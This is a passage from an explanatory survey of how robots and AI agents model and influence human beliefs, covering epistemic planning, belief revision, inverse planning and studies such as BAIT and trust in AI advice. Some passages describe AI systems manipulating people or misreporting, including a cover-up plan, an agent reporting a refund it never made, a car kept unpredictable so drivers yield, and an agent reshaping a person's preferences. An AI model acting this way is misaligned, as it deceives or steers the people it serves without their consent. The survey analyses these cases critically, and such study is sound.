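Her initial 95% is also awkward, because the designer has to round it up to belief or down to ignorance. Using a fixed cut-off can produce combinations of beliefs that Kripke models do not allow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives an example with a 95% cut-off, where two claims are each 96% likely but their conjunction is only 94% likely. A person would then believe each claim but not their conjunction.

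The owner's arrow from *move* to *nothing* represents what she believes the robot did, and the modeller has to decide where it leads. Bolander admits that designing event models for people who see different things is far from trivial. One shortcut he describes is to set the arrows by location, so that anyone outside the room believes nothing happened. That works for an owner across town but not for one upstairs who hears the door.

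People may not know who is acting. Singh and Khemani point out that standard models assume everyone is aware of every agent, and extend the models to drop this assumption. Their main example is a team of search vehicles that join and leave a mission. The assumption would also fail for an office worker who doesn't know that a colleague's software agent can edit her calendar.

A simple way to model a spoken report is as a public announcement, which deletes every world in which the announced sentence is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) notes that this assumes announcements are true and that everybody accepts them without question. The basic logic therefore isn't useful for modelling a customer-service agent that reports a refund it never made. More elaborate versions allow for less trusting listeners.

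### Epistemic planning and its cost

Event models predict what people will believe after an action, and epistemic planning uses the predictions to choose actions that reach a goal, which may itself mention beliefs. In Bolander's main example, a father has to collect his daughter's birthday present and wrap it without her finding out:

$$\text{at home} \;\wedge\; \text{has present} \;\wedge\; \text{present wrapped} \;\wedge\; \neg K_{\text{daughter}}(\text{has present})$$

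If the daughter is at home, she will see anything he wraps there, so the planner has him wrap it at the post office.

The same method can find ways to inform people. In a variation, there are two post offices and the father doesn't know which has the parcel. An employee who shares his goal works out that he needs to know this to get the present, so she tells him before he asks. A household robot could use the same reasoning to leave a note about the plates. But the father's own plan is to keep somebody ignorant, and the method can produce a plan for a birthday surprise or a cover-up, depending on the goal the designer writes.

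Even working out what people will believe after a given series of events can take a lot of computation. With public announcements alone, the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Aucher and Schwarzentruber (2013) proved in *On the Complexity of Dynamic Epistemic Logic* that the task is PSPACE-complete with general event models. The memory needed still grows only polynomially, but computer scientists expect the worst cases to take exponential time. Models also tend to grow with every event, because each new world is a pair of an old world and an event.

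Planning is harder still. If preconditions mention only physical facts and actions change only beliefs, deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete too, according to Bolander. (*Design of a Solver for Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* (2019) lists a looser bound for this case.) For actions that change physical facts, such as moving plates, *Design of a Solver* classifies the problem as non-elementary, which means that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time. The growth comes from the layers of belief in the goal, each of which adds one exponential to an upper bound that Bolander cites.

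When preconditions mention beliefs, there may be no general method for deciding whether a plan exists. In *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, Achilleos (2026) settled the simplest case that was still open, where preconditions may refer to what someone believes but not to beliefs about beliefs, and actions change no physical facts. He proved that with two or more agents the problem is undecidable, which means no program can answer correctly in every case. Honest speech needs preconditions of this kind. In Bolander's model of a sincere answer, a person can say "yes" only if she knows that the answer is yes.

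The proof uses Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle known to be undecidable. Each tile has one string of digits on the top and another on the bottom, such as 1 over 101, 10 over 00, and 011 over 11. The task is to line up tiles, with repeats allowed, so that the two rows match. Here the order first, third, second, third gives 101110011 in both rows. Achilleos translates any set of tiles into a planning problem. The plan first adds tiles, storing the two rows as two chains of possible worlds, and then removes matching digits from the ends. The plan succeeds only if nothing is left over, so a general method for finding plans would also solve every tile puzzle.

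This rules out a method that works on all problems, but a planner can still solve particular ones. The planner of Klassen, Muise and McIlraith, for example, solved a problem in which eight agents exchange secrets. The results are more worrying for an office where many people and agents report to each other than for a small setting, such as a kitchen with one robot and one owner.

### Revising and updating

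Simple dynamic epistemic logic fails when the owner reads the note saying that the plates are in the corner cupboard. The only world she considered possible has the plates on the right, and the note eliminates it. In this logic, a person believes whatever is true in all the worlds she considers possible, so with no worlds left, the owner believes everything, including contradictions.

Bayes' rule has a similar gap. After learning $s$, a person's new probability for $x$ is

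$$p'(x) = \frac{p(s \wedge x)}{p(s)}$$

If she was certain that $s$ was false, this means dividing by zero. She can avoid the problem at first by never being certain of anything. But as soon as she learns something by this rule, its probability becomes 1, and no later update by the rule can lower it.

Belief revision is the study of how to give up a belief sensibly. The dominant theory comes from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, whose initials give it the name AGM. It represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences $K$ that contains everything following from them. Expansion ($+$) adds a sentence, and contraction ($\div$) removes one, along with whatever else has to go so that the remaining sentences no longer imply it. Revision ($*$) combines the two by making room for the new sentence and then adding it:

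$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

The owner removes her beliefs that the plates are on the right and that they are not in the corner, then adds the belief that they are in the corner.

When new information contradicts what a person believes, there are often several sets of beliefs they could give up to accept it. AGM ranks beliefs by how reluctant the person is to give them up. A robot that knows only someone's current beliefs therefore can't predict how they will react to such news. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people believe that a party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, one of its members, will vote for it. One holds these as separate beliefs, while the other expects Ms Smith to vote for the subsidy because the party supports it. When both learn that the party is against the subsidy, the first still expects her to vote for it and the second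 doesn't.

AGM requires a person to accept whatever she is told, which is the theory's most disputed rule for revision. In one alternative, she accepts only sentences from a set she finds credible. This set can also reflect her model of the agent. If she has caught the robot in several mistakes, its note may not change her beliefs.

AGM also assumes that the world stays the same while the agent's information about it improves. Computer scientists usually call this "revision" and use "updating" for cases where the world itself has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the difference with a table that holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. If someone tells you that there is a book on the table, you conclude that there is no magazine. But if they tell you that a person has just put a book there, you shouldn't conclude this, because the magazine may have been there all along.

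An agent's message can leave it unclear whether the world has changed or the listener's earlier belief was wrong. "The plates are in the corner cupboard" could mean that the robot has moved them or that the owner was wrong about where they were. If she revises when she should update, she concludes that she misremembered where the plates were at breakfast, and she may start to doubt other, accurate memories. The slightly longer message "I moved the plates to the corner cupboard" prevents this.

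Alberto Mendelzon and Hirofumi Katsuno developed a separate logic for updating, which includes the option of attaching a time to every belief. *A Knowledge-Based Framework for Belief Change, Part II* (1994) argues that their version of updating depends on strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI. The POMDP equation handles both kinds of change in one step, since $T$ allows for changes in the world and $O$ brings in new information about it. An owner who suspects nothing is in effect using a $T$ in which the world stays the same.

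### A single number that drifts

A much cheaper representation keeps only one number, which the person estimates and adjusts with experience. It could be the owner's estimate $\theta$ of how often the robot moves things. After each meal she shifts it a little towards what she has just seen:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\,(x - \theta)$$

Here $x$ is 1 if she found something moved and 0 if she didn't, and $\eta$ sets how quickly she learns. With $\theta = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.1$, one discovery raises her estimate to 0.28. If she is then 95% sure where the plates are and hears a door, her confidence falls to 44% instead of 54%. Ten meals without a discovery would instead lower her estimate from 0.2 to 0.07, and the same noise would leave her 78% sure.

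But $x$ depends on what she noticed, which may differ from what the robot did. A robot that keeps moving things she seldom looks for will gradually convince her that it moves nothing. Her model gets worse with experience, even though each adjustment is reasonable given what she saw.

One number can't describe where the plates are or what she thinks the robot believes, but a robot could estimate the number from a small amount of her behaviour, whereas richer belief dynamics take more data to learn. The table compares the four representations in their basic forms.

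| | Degrees of confidence | Beliefs about beliefs | Recovery when a certainty proves false | Where the human's model of the agent enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities over states | Yes | Only if the designer adds them to the states | No | The assumed policy and observation probabilities |
| Epistemic logic with event models | No | Yes, to any depth | No | The arrows between events |
| AGM belief revision | Only a ranking of what to give up first | No | Yes | Which messages count as credible, in some variants |
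| A single drifting number | For one quantity | No | Yes, gradually | The number can itself be the model |

### Logical omniscience

All of these representations except the drifting number assume that people never miss an inference, which philosophers call logical omniscience. In a Kripke model, a person who believes $\varphi$ and believes that $\varphi$ implies $\psi$ also believes $\psi$, because $\psi$ holds in every world where the other two do. She also believes every theorem of logic, however long its proof. AGM assumes omniscience by including every consequence of a person's beliefs in the belief set. Bayesian models assume a version of it, because a consistent set of probabilities gives every logical truth a probability of 1.

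A well-known puzzle shows how much this requires of people. Three children have been playing in mud, and each can see the others' foreheads but not her own. Their father says that at least one forehead is muddy, then repeatedly asks anyone who knows whether her own is muddy to step forward. The first time, nobody moves. The second time, some but not all step forward, and the third time the rest do.

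Two of the three children are muddy. If only one were, she would have seen two clean foreheads and stepped forward at the first request. When nobody does, all three learn that at least two of them are muddy. Each muddy child sees only one other, so she steps forward at the second request. The clean child then works out that she is clean. The logic assumes that all three children make these inferences instantly and rely on each other to do so. Real children might stand still without reasoning this way, and anyone who drew conclusions from that would be wrong.

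Isaac Levi, a philosopher who helped found the study of belief revision, defended the idealisation by interpreting a belief set as what a person is committed to believing, whether or not she has worked it out. This makes sense as a standard for judging her reasoning, but it is less helpful to a robot predicting which cupboard she will open, because she acts on the conclusions she has actually drawn. Some logicians have instead modelled people with limited reasoning power, or stored only a finite list of basic beliefs. However, the usual operations on such a list still assume that the person can tell what follows from it.

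Assuming that people are logically omniscient is risky for an agent that is trying to keep them informed, because the agent will tend to overestimate what they know. Suppose an office assistant tells a user that it has cancelled the Thursday meeting series, and she already knows that next month's budget review belongs to that series. A logically omniscient user would know at once that the review is off, so an assistant that modelled her this way would not mention it. The real user might never connect the two facts, and would then spend the evening before the review preparing for it.

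## Learning from behaviour how a person's beliefs change

A robot that represents its owner's beliefs still has to find out what they are, and it can infer them from her behaviour. If she walks past the corner cupboard and opens the right-hand one, she probably thinks the plates are on the right. Observing her is easier than asking her, because few people would tolerate frequent questions about their beliefs, and they can't always say how sure they are.

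### Working back from actions to beliefs

People draw conclusions like this about each other all day. Psychologists call the ability theory of mind, which means attributing beliefs, desires and other mental states to oneself and others. One way to program a version of it is inverse planning, also known as Bayesian theory of mind. Ordinary planning starts from beliefs and a goal and finds a sensible action. Inverse planning repeats that calculation for many combinations of a belief state $b$ and a goal $g$ that a person might have. It then uses Bayes' rule to favour the combinations that make her actual actions $a$ likely:

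$$P(b, g \mid a) \propto P(a \mid b, g)\,P(b, g)$$

In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested a model of this kind, LaBToM, on animations of a player in a maze. The player is trying to reach one of four gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and the keys may be in closed boxes. Viewers can't see into the boxes and don't know which gem the player wants. They judge how likely it is that the player believes, for example, that box 3 is empty.

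LaBToM lists every arrangement of keys that fits what the viewer can see, then lists possible belief states, each of which divides three equal shares of probability among the arrangements. For every pairing of a belief state with a gem, it estimates the cost of each move by averaging over the arrangements the player considers possible, and treats the player as Boltzmann-rational about these costs. When the player opens a box and finds it empty, LaBToM removes every arrangement with a key in that box from the player's beliefs. A language model translates English sentences into statements about probability. In the fitted version, a player needs to give something a probability of at least 0.75 to "believe" it, 0.95 to think it "must" be true, and 0.20 to think it "might" be true.

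In one animation, the player walks away from box 3, finds box 2 empty, and turns back towards box 3. At first, both LaBToM and the human viewers rate it fairly likely that the player believes box 3 is empty. Both ratings fall when the player turns back. Their ratings of how likely the player was to believe this at the start fall less sharply, because the player may have been sure that box 3 was empty or may just have thought box 2 was more promising.

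Ying and colleagues asked 42 people to write sentences about the player's beliefs and almost 200 others to rate a selection of them. LaBToM's ratings correlated at 0.76 with the average human ratings. The best general-purpose model they prompted, GPT-4o from 2024, reached 0.52. A version of LaBToM that assumed the player already knew where the keys were reached only 0.10, so most of the model's success came from allowing for the player's ignorance and mistakes.

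The human raters were also guessing at the player's beliefs, so the correlation shows that LaBToM infers beliefs much as they do, but both may be wrong. The method also needs much more computation as the world grows. Even if probability is divided into only three equal shares, ten possible arrangements of keys allow 220 belief states, and a hundred allow 171,700. A real kitchen has far more than a hundred possible arrangements.

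A robot could save effort by concentrating on beliefs that affect what a person does. In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025) had 41 people watch similar animations and rank three statements about the player's beliefs by how natural each seemed as a description. The best single predictor of the rankings was causal relevance, which measures whether the player would have acted differently with a different belief. Its correlation with the rankings was 0.81, against 0.36 for the probability that the statement was true. The researchers had chosen only plausible statements, however, so differences in probability could explain less of the rankings. In the kitchen, a belief about where the plates are would be relevant at dinner time, unlike a belief about the colour of the cupboard's back wall.

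### Finding a false belief in a rescue team

A stronger test needs a person whose false belief the experimenters already know about. Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard (2021), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*, created false beliefs by giving teammates conflicting instructions. Teams of three searched a collapsed office building in the video game Minecraft for injured victims, and could leave numbered markers near doorways for their teammates. Two players received a legend in which marker 1 meant "no victim here" and marker 2 meant "regular victim". The third player's legend swapped the two meanings. Nobody warned the players that their legends might differ.

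The researchers' program, ToMCAT, estimated who had the reversed legend by recording when a victim appeared on a player's screen and which marker the player then put down. Someone who places marker 1 straight after seeing a victim is probably using the reversed legend. But players could talk to each other and agree on a common meaning, so ToMCAT kept a separate estimate of the legend the team had adopted.

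Across 52 missions, ToMCAT identified the right player 65% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. On 12 further missions, it was right only 41% of the time. Human observers of those 12 missions scored 33%, no better than guessing, but ToMCAT's lead over them amounts to a single mission.

Many of the errors came from players who barely used the markers or used them for something else. One player used marker 2 to show which rooms had rubble to clear, and ToMCAT interpreted this as a false belief about victims. The program also assumed that players noticed every victim on their screens, and it couldn't use what they said to each other. Its designers had built in the fact that exactly one of the three players had the reversed legend, which gave it a large advantage over a household robot that has to work out whether anyone is mistaken.

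### Why behaviour does not separate beliefs from preferences

ToMCAT inferred that the player with the rubble had a different belief, when the player actually had a different purpose. The same mistake is possible whenever an owner opens a cupboard that doesn't hold the plates. She may think the plates are in there, or she may know they aren't and want a mug.

A small calculation shows how far this goes. Suppose the plates must be in one of two cupboards, and the owner gives probability $b$ to the right-hand one. Opening the cupboard with the plates in it is worth $v$ more to her than opening the other. Her expected advantage from trying the right-hand cupboard first is then

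$$Q(\text{right}) - Q(\text{corner}) = v\,(2b - 1)$$

If she is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$ and tries the right-hand cupboard first 88% of the time, this advantage must be 2. We can't infer anything else from her behaviour. She could be 95% sure that the plates are on the right and want them moderately ($v = 2.2$), or be 75% sure and want them more ($v = 4$). She could also be 75% sure that they are in the corner and be trying to avoid them ($v = -4$).

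All three explanations fit her past behaviour equally well, but they make different predictions about what she will do if the robot leaves a note that convinces her the plates are in the corner. The first predicts that she will go to the corner about 90% of the time, and the second predicts 98%. The third predicts that she will go to the right-hand cupboard 98% of the time. The robot therefore can't predict a note's effect from her past behaviour alone, because the note changes the belief that the robot couldn't determine.

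*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives a similar example from poker. Alice has a strong hand and can call or fold. Bob can beat her only if he holds one particular pair of cards, which is improbable, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and judges from the odds that she will win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judges from his confidence that he will. Both explanations account for her call, although they give her opposite desires and opposite beliefs.

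Their general result covers every kind of irrationality, including false beliefs. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which says what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns what she wants into behaviour. The planner contains all her reasoning, mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. Watching a person for longer doesn't help, because the result holds even if the observer knows what she would do in every situation. If a robot can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

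Preferring simple explanations doesn't help an observer work out what the owner wants, because the simplest ones are useless. In one, she wants nothing and merely behaves as she does. In another, she wants, at each moment, to perform exactly the action she performs. In a third, she wants the opposite and always chooses the worst option. Given a full description of her behaviour, a program can produce any of these in a few extra lines. An explanation that people would find reasonable has to specify her particular biases and how strong they are, which takes more lines. Any reasonable explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length that reverses both what she wants and how she pursues it.

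The proof about arbitrary planners is sound, but the argument about simplicity is less certain. It depends on measuring simplicity in a "reasonable" programming language, a notion nobody has fully defined. The claim that the reasonable explanation is more complicated is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence about how much human judgements of rationality vary. Still, anyone who wants to infer beliefs from behaviour has to add assumptions that the behaviour doesn't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and point out that people must share some of them, since people often agree about what others want and where they have gone wrong.

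### Assumptions that get round it

LaBToM assumes that the player has one of four goals and is approximately rational, and ToMCAT assumes that each marker has one of two meanings. The rubble example shows what happens when a person does something these options don't cover.

Economists have faced the same difficulty for decades when estimating what people want from the choices they make. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare economists' methods with those of machine learning, and explain the difficulty partly by comparing how many quantities behaviour reveals with how many are unknown. In a problem with ten states and three actions, a complete record of someone's behaviour contains 20 independent numbers, two probabilities for each state. Describing that person's beliefs about where each action leads takes 270 numbers, and describing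 the rewards takes more.

If the observer knows what someone wants, her actions can reveal what she believes. Rawat and Rust describe a study that used professional tennis players' choices of where to serve to estimate how likely they thought each serve was to win. It was safe to assume that the players wanted to win the game, but the study also had to restrict the form their beliefs could take. A robot is in a similar position when its owner has just said she is going to lay the table.

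Economists more often make the opposite assumption, called rational expectations, that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. This lets them infer people's rewards from their behaviour. The assumption is a poor choice for a robot looking for false beliefs, because it rules them out.

Another method fixes the reward for one action in every situation. For example, a study of people reading serial fiction online set the value of giving up at zero and measured the value of reading on relative to that. This helps to identify rewards once the observer has settled what people believe. Rawat and Rust warn that the choice of fixed value is "far from innocuous". If that value is wrong, the model can fit past behaviour perfectly but mispredict what people will do when circumstances change.

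Watching the same person in different conditions can also help. If the cupboards had glass doors and the owner always went straight to the plates, the robot could reasonably conclude that she wants plates, and that a false belief explains why she opens the wrong solid door. This works only if she wants the same thing on both occasions and picks sensibly when she can see. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point about Alice. One could watch how she plays when she knows Bob's cards, but inferring her preferences from that already requires some assumptions about her rationality.

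People also get better at things, and a method that ignores this may mistake a beginner's errors for preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still learning how to get what she wants. It considers learners whose average shortfall from the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero, and learners whose behaviour approaches a Boltzmann-rational policy. For each, it proves either that some methods can recover her reward function with guarantees or that no such guarantee is possible. The paper aims to infer what a learner wants, but to predict the effects of its own actions, a robot also needs to know how she learns.

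### Belief change as a dynamical system

Engineers describe a moving object by its current state and a rule that gives the next state. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, describe a learner in the same way. The state is a list of numbers $\theta_H$ that represents what she currently assumes about something, such as how far a robot arm moves when she gives it a command. A learning function $f_L$ gives her next assumption from her initial one, the physical states $x$ she has seen and the actions $u_H$ she has taken:

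$$\theta_H^{t+1} = f_L(\theta_H^0,\; x^{0:t+1},\; u_H^{0:t})$$

The robot's actions appear here indirectly, because they affect what she sees.

Tian and colleagues don't assume that people follow Bayes' rule or any other particular method. They use a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to represent $f_L$ and fit it to recordings of people who are still learning. Since nobody can record $\theta_H$, the fit relies on their actions. It looks for the network weights $w$ and the initial assumption that make those actions most likely:

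$$\max_{w,\,\theta_H^0} \sum_{\text{recordings}} \sum_{t} \log P(u_H^t \mid x^t; \theta_H^t) \quad \text{where } \theta_H^{t+1} = f_L^{\,w}(\theta_H^0, x^{0:t+1}, u_H^{0:t})$$

The probability of an action comes from inverse planning again, with a Boltzmann-rational person who acts on her current $\theta_H$. But her assumptions change at every step, so in principle the computer has to solve a new planning problem at every step of every recording, and repeat the work each time it adjusts the network. To make this feasible, the researchers simplify the person's planning problem. She assumes that the next state depends linearly on the current state and her action, and her costs are quadratic:

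$$x^{t+1} = A x^t + B u_H^t, \qquad r_H = -x^\top Q x - u_H^\top R u_H$$

Here $Q$ sets how much she minds being away from the target and $R$ how much she minds effort. Control engineers have known since the 1960s that her best action is $-Kx$, where a standard equation gives $K$ from $A$, $B$, $Q$ and $R$. With Boltzmann noise, her actions follow a bell curve centred on that best action. The computer can also calculate how the curve shifts when $\theta_H$ changes, which it needs to train the network.

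A one-dimensional example shows how a person's commands reveal what she assumes about the arm. Let $A$, $Q$ and $R$ all equal 1. If she thinks the arm moves one unit per unit of command ($B = 1$), she will send a command equal to 62% of the remaining distance. If she thinks it moves only half a unit ($B = 0.5$), she will send 78%. When her commands rise from 62% to 78% over a few minutes, the fitted value of $B$ falls from 1 to 0.5, indicating that she has learned how sluggish the arm is.

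It can conclude this only because it treats her costs as known. A person who still thought that $B = 1$, but had come to mind effort less ($R = 0.36$), would also send 78%, with exactly the same scatter. In their teaching experiments, Tian and colleagues assume that people know the goal and have fixed costs. They acknowledge that if someone has a bias the model leaves out, such as short-sightedness, the network will adjust $\theta_H$ to compensate, and the robot could then influence that person in unintended ways.

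### Teaching people to steer a robot arm

Once a robot has an estimate of $f_L$, it can plan with it. Tian and colleagues add $\theta_H$ to the state of an MDP and reward the robot for bringing it close to the true value $\theta^*$ while interfering as little as possible:

$$r_R = -\lVert \theta_H - \theta^* \rVert^2 - \lVert u - u_H \rVert^2$$

The arm receives a command, $u$, that is an equal mix of the person's and the robot's. In simulations, where the researchers knew $\theta_H$, this robot corrected simulated people's assumptions much faster than they would have alone, and about as fast as a robot that knew the true learning function. It usually stopped interfering once they had learned, but one simulated person ignored small errors and never quite finished learning, so the robot kept interfering.

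In the study with real people, 12 volunteers first steered an arm without help to supply data for $f_L$. Ten others then took part in the test. They pointed a finger at a webcam to guide the arm around four targets in a diamond, while the software made the arm drift in one direction. Each person steered for about three minutes with the teaching robot and about three minutes without it, with a different direction of drift each time.

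With the teaching robot, people's commands were significantly closer to the best possible ones ($F(1,19) = 12.943$, $p = 0.001$), but people didn't rate their performance or their understanding of the arm significantly higher than without teaching ($p = 0.689$ and $p = 0.299$). The researchers suggest that the sessions may have been too short for people to notice the difference.

These figures show better steering, which is only indirect evidence of better beliefs. The sample was small and entirely technical, so we can infer little from them about how well one learning function would fit a wider public. At the beginning, the robot exaggerated the drift, so people saw the arm behave worse than it would have done by itself. This evidence was, strictly speaking, misleading, but people's steering improved after they saw it.

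### Keeping drivers unsure whether a car will give way

Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, use a model of changing beliefs for a different purpose. Their robot is a car that must repeatedly merge in front of the same human driver. If the car always gives way, the driver learns this and stops letting it in, so a planner that treats each merge as a separate event does worse over time.

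BAIT represents the driver with two quantities that change at different speeds. The slow one is her belief $\phi$ about the car, which runs from 0 if she thinks it will assert itself to 1 if she thinks it will give way. The fast one is her driving strategy $z$, which sets how much weight she puts on making progress and on avoiding a collision. When $\phi$ is high, $z$ drifts towards progress. Her actions depend on $z$ alone, so the car never directly observes the effect of her belief.

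BAIT estimates both with a particle filter, a method that keeps many guesses at once, gives more weight to those that fit the evidence and replaces the poor ones. The filter's upper layer has 20 guesses about $\phi$, and its lower layer has 50 guesses about $z$ for each of them. The driver's recent actions determine the weights in the lower layer. A guess about $\phi$ gains weight if its guesses about $z$ explain her actions well.

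Mun and colleagues say that a driver's actions aren't enough to recover her belief, so they also use the gap between the cars and how fast it is closing. If the car has just cut in sharply, the filter assumes that the driver now expects it to do so again. It updates its estimate as described earlier, by mixing a quarter of each new observation into the old estimate. Mun and colleagues make the inference possible by assuming how the driver learns, whereas Tian and colleagues tried to find that out from data.

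The planner then weighs influence against trust:

$$C_{\text{belief}} = \beta\, C_{\text{influence}} + (1-\beta)\, C_{\text{trust}}$$

(This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one for Boltzmann rationality.) Both costs depend mainly on the driver's uncertainty about the car, measured by entropy $\mathcal{H}$, which is 0 when she is sure either way and 1 when $\phi = 0.5$. The trust cost is lowest when she is certain that the car will give way. The influence cost is

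$$C_{\text{influence}} = 0.8\,(1 - \mathcal{H}(\phi))^2 + 0.2\,\phi^2$$

This equals 1 if she is sure that the car will give way and 0.8 if she is sure that it won't. It is lowest, at about 0.03, when she thinks there is roughly a one in three chance. So with $\beta = 1$, the car tries to keep her unsure. A separate constraint rules out any plan with too high a risk of collision or of failing to merge. The adaptive version can switch between $\beta = 0$ and $\beta = 1$ from one merge to the next. It chooses influence when fewer than 60% of its last five merges have succeeded or when $\phi$ rises above 0.7.

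In simulation, each version met 30 simulated drivers 20 times. The researchers measured how far the drivers advanced in their lane, so a lower figure means they gave way more. The total was 1,958 with pure trust and 1,534 with pure influence, a drop of 22%, with the adaptive version in between. A predictably assertive car did no better than the trusting one, at 1,963. Mun and colleagues conclude that drivers keep yielding because the car is unpredictable. But this result follows partly from how they programmed the simulated drivers, who turned cautious when uncertain and aggressive after a spell of certainty.

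The evidence from people is more informative. Thirty volunteers drove in the same simulated road scene, using a steering wheel and pedals, and encountered each version 20 times. The table gives their median ratings on a seven-point scale.

| | Trust only | Adaptive | Influence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the car to behave safely | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Felt comfortable | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Felt tense or uneasy | 3 | 5 | 5 |

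Drivers gave way to the adaptive car significantly more than to the trusting car, but there was no significant difference between the adaptive and influence-only cars ($p = 0.811$). Drivers trusted the adaptive car more than the influence-only car, but their median trust rating of 3 was still below the middle of the scale, and they felt as tense with the adaptive car as with the influence-only one.

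It is hard to say how well the filter tracked these volunteers' beliefs. The reported errors are small, but they were measured against "true" beliefs from a calculation that pulled those beliefs towards the same gap-based estimate the filter uses, so the two were likely to agree whatever the drivers thought.

Mun and colleagues also ran the adaptive version on a real electric vehicle, which merged ahead of a human-driven car in ten encounters in a scaled-down setup of the scene. The human driver consistently gave way. This shows that the method runs fast enough for a real car, but they didn't compare it with another controller on the road.

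### The same model can inform or steer

Tian and colleagues use a model of belief change to teach people the truth, while Mun and colleagues use one to keep drivers yielding. The difference is in the objective. The arm's reward contains $\theta^*$, the arm's true behaviour. If a designer replaced $\theta^*$ with any other number, the same planner would lead people towards that number, and a more accurate $f_L$ would help it do so sooner. BAIT's two costs score the driver's beliefs without comparing them with what the car is going to do.

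Tian and colleagues' simulations go beyond teaching. In one, a person wants to put an object in one of three trays and hasn't noticed that only one has room. The robot is rewarded only for finishing the task in the right tray with little interference, but it pushes hard at the start because it predicts that she will then change her goal and need less help later. The result seems helpful, since the robot is right about the trays. But the model represents it as a change in what she wants, when she may have wanted a tray with room all along and been wrong about which one that was. A robot that can't distinguish correcting a belief from changing a preference could change people's preferences while its designers think it is correcting their beliefs.

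BAIT may influence drivers without giving them a false belief. The car makes them uncertain by being hard to predict, and their uncertainty is accurate because the car is in fact unpredictable. A rule against causing false beliefs would therefore permit this influence. The influence also has some justification, since drivers who were sure the car would yield took advantage of it, and it couldn't merge without some way to make them yield. But it made the drivers less comfortable, and the cost function has no term for whether they would have agreed to that.

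Better knowledge of what people want wouldn't solve the problem either. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider an agent that can change a person's behaviour. The agent is nearly certain that her real preferences would stay the same, but it assigns a small probability to her coming to want whatever she starts to pursue. If the new aim is easy enough to satisfy and does little damage to the old one, the agent expects a higher score from changing her behaviour. They compare this to manipulative advertising, where a system gets people to buy a product and then treats the purchase as proof that they like it.

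In the kitchen, an accurate model might predict that an owner notices only when the robot moves things she uses every day. A robot rewarded for keeping her well informed would then leave notes about anything else it moved, but one rewarded for getting few complaints could use the same prediction to rearrange the cupboards she seldom opens.

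## How real people update their beliefs when dealing with AI

Tian and colleagues fitted their learning function to twelve people steering a robot arm, and Mun and colleagues mostly assumed how drivers learn. Larger experiments now show how people respond when an AI gives them answers or arguments, and any model of belief dynamics has to fit the results. A simple Bayesian responds to every piece of informative evidence, ignores the order it comes in, knows how the AI chooses what to say, and forgets nothing. Real people differ from this Bayesian in all four ways, though a Bayesian with unusual assumptions could often behave as they do.

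### Ratings that don't move

People often don't change their minds about an AI after learning whether its answer was correct, or at least don't report that they have. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each worked with an AI on ten trials of grammar, ten of travel planning and ten of questions about pictures. On every trial, participants saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it, and learned whether it was correct. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be correct in future. The rating stayed the same in 67.3% of the 7,200 trials and moved by less than five points in another 9.1%.

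The researchers compared these ratings with a Bayesian benchmark. Suppose someone starts out thinking that the AI is right with probability $p_0$, and holds this view as firmly as if she had already seen $S$ answers. After $c$ correct answers and $f$ wrong ones, her new probability should be

$$\frac{S\,p_0 + c}{S + c + f}$$

With $p_0 = 0.7$ and $S = 10$, one correct answer raises it to 73% and one wrong answer lowers it to 64%.

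On average, people's ratings moved about half as far as the Bayesian benchmark (a slope of 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match). In trials where the rating changed, the slope was 0.95. A model in which everyone always moves half as far as a Bayesian would therefore match the average but describe few individual trials.

Biswas and colleagues propose two stages instead, which they call a belief update gate. Leaving out their control variables, it works like this:

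$$b_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} b + \eta\,(y - b) & \text{with probability } g(|y - b|) \\ b & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $b$ is the old rating, and $y$ is 1 if the AI was correct and 0 if it wasn't. The function $g$ gives the chance that the rating changes at all, and this chance rises with the size of the surprise. If someone rates the AI at 80%, the odds of a change are about 2.2 times as high after a wrong answer as after a correct one. If the rating does change, $\eta$ (fitted at about 0.19) sets how far it moves. The structure comes from a "double hurdle" model that Timo Henckel and three other economists published in 2022.

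The slope of 0.95 comes only from trials where the rating changed, and selecting those trials also selects bigger changes. The slope therefore doesn't show that people reason like Bayesians when they do update, and Biswas and colleagues treat it only as a description.

A person's belief can change even when their rating doesn't. Someone who rounds to the nearest ten may keep answering 70 while her belief drifts from 70% to 73%. Rounding explains the unchanged ratings better than it explains the low average slope, because a Bayesian's rounded ratings should catch up as evidence accumulates. Ten trials may be too few for that, though.

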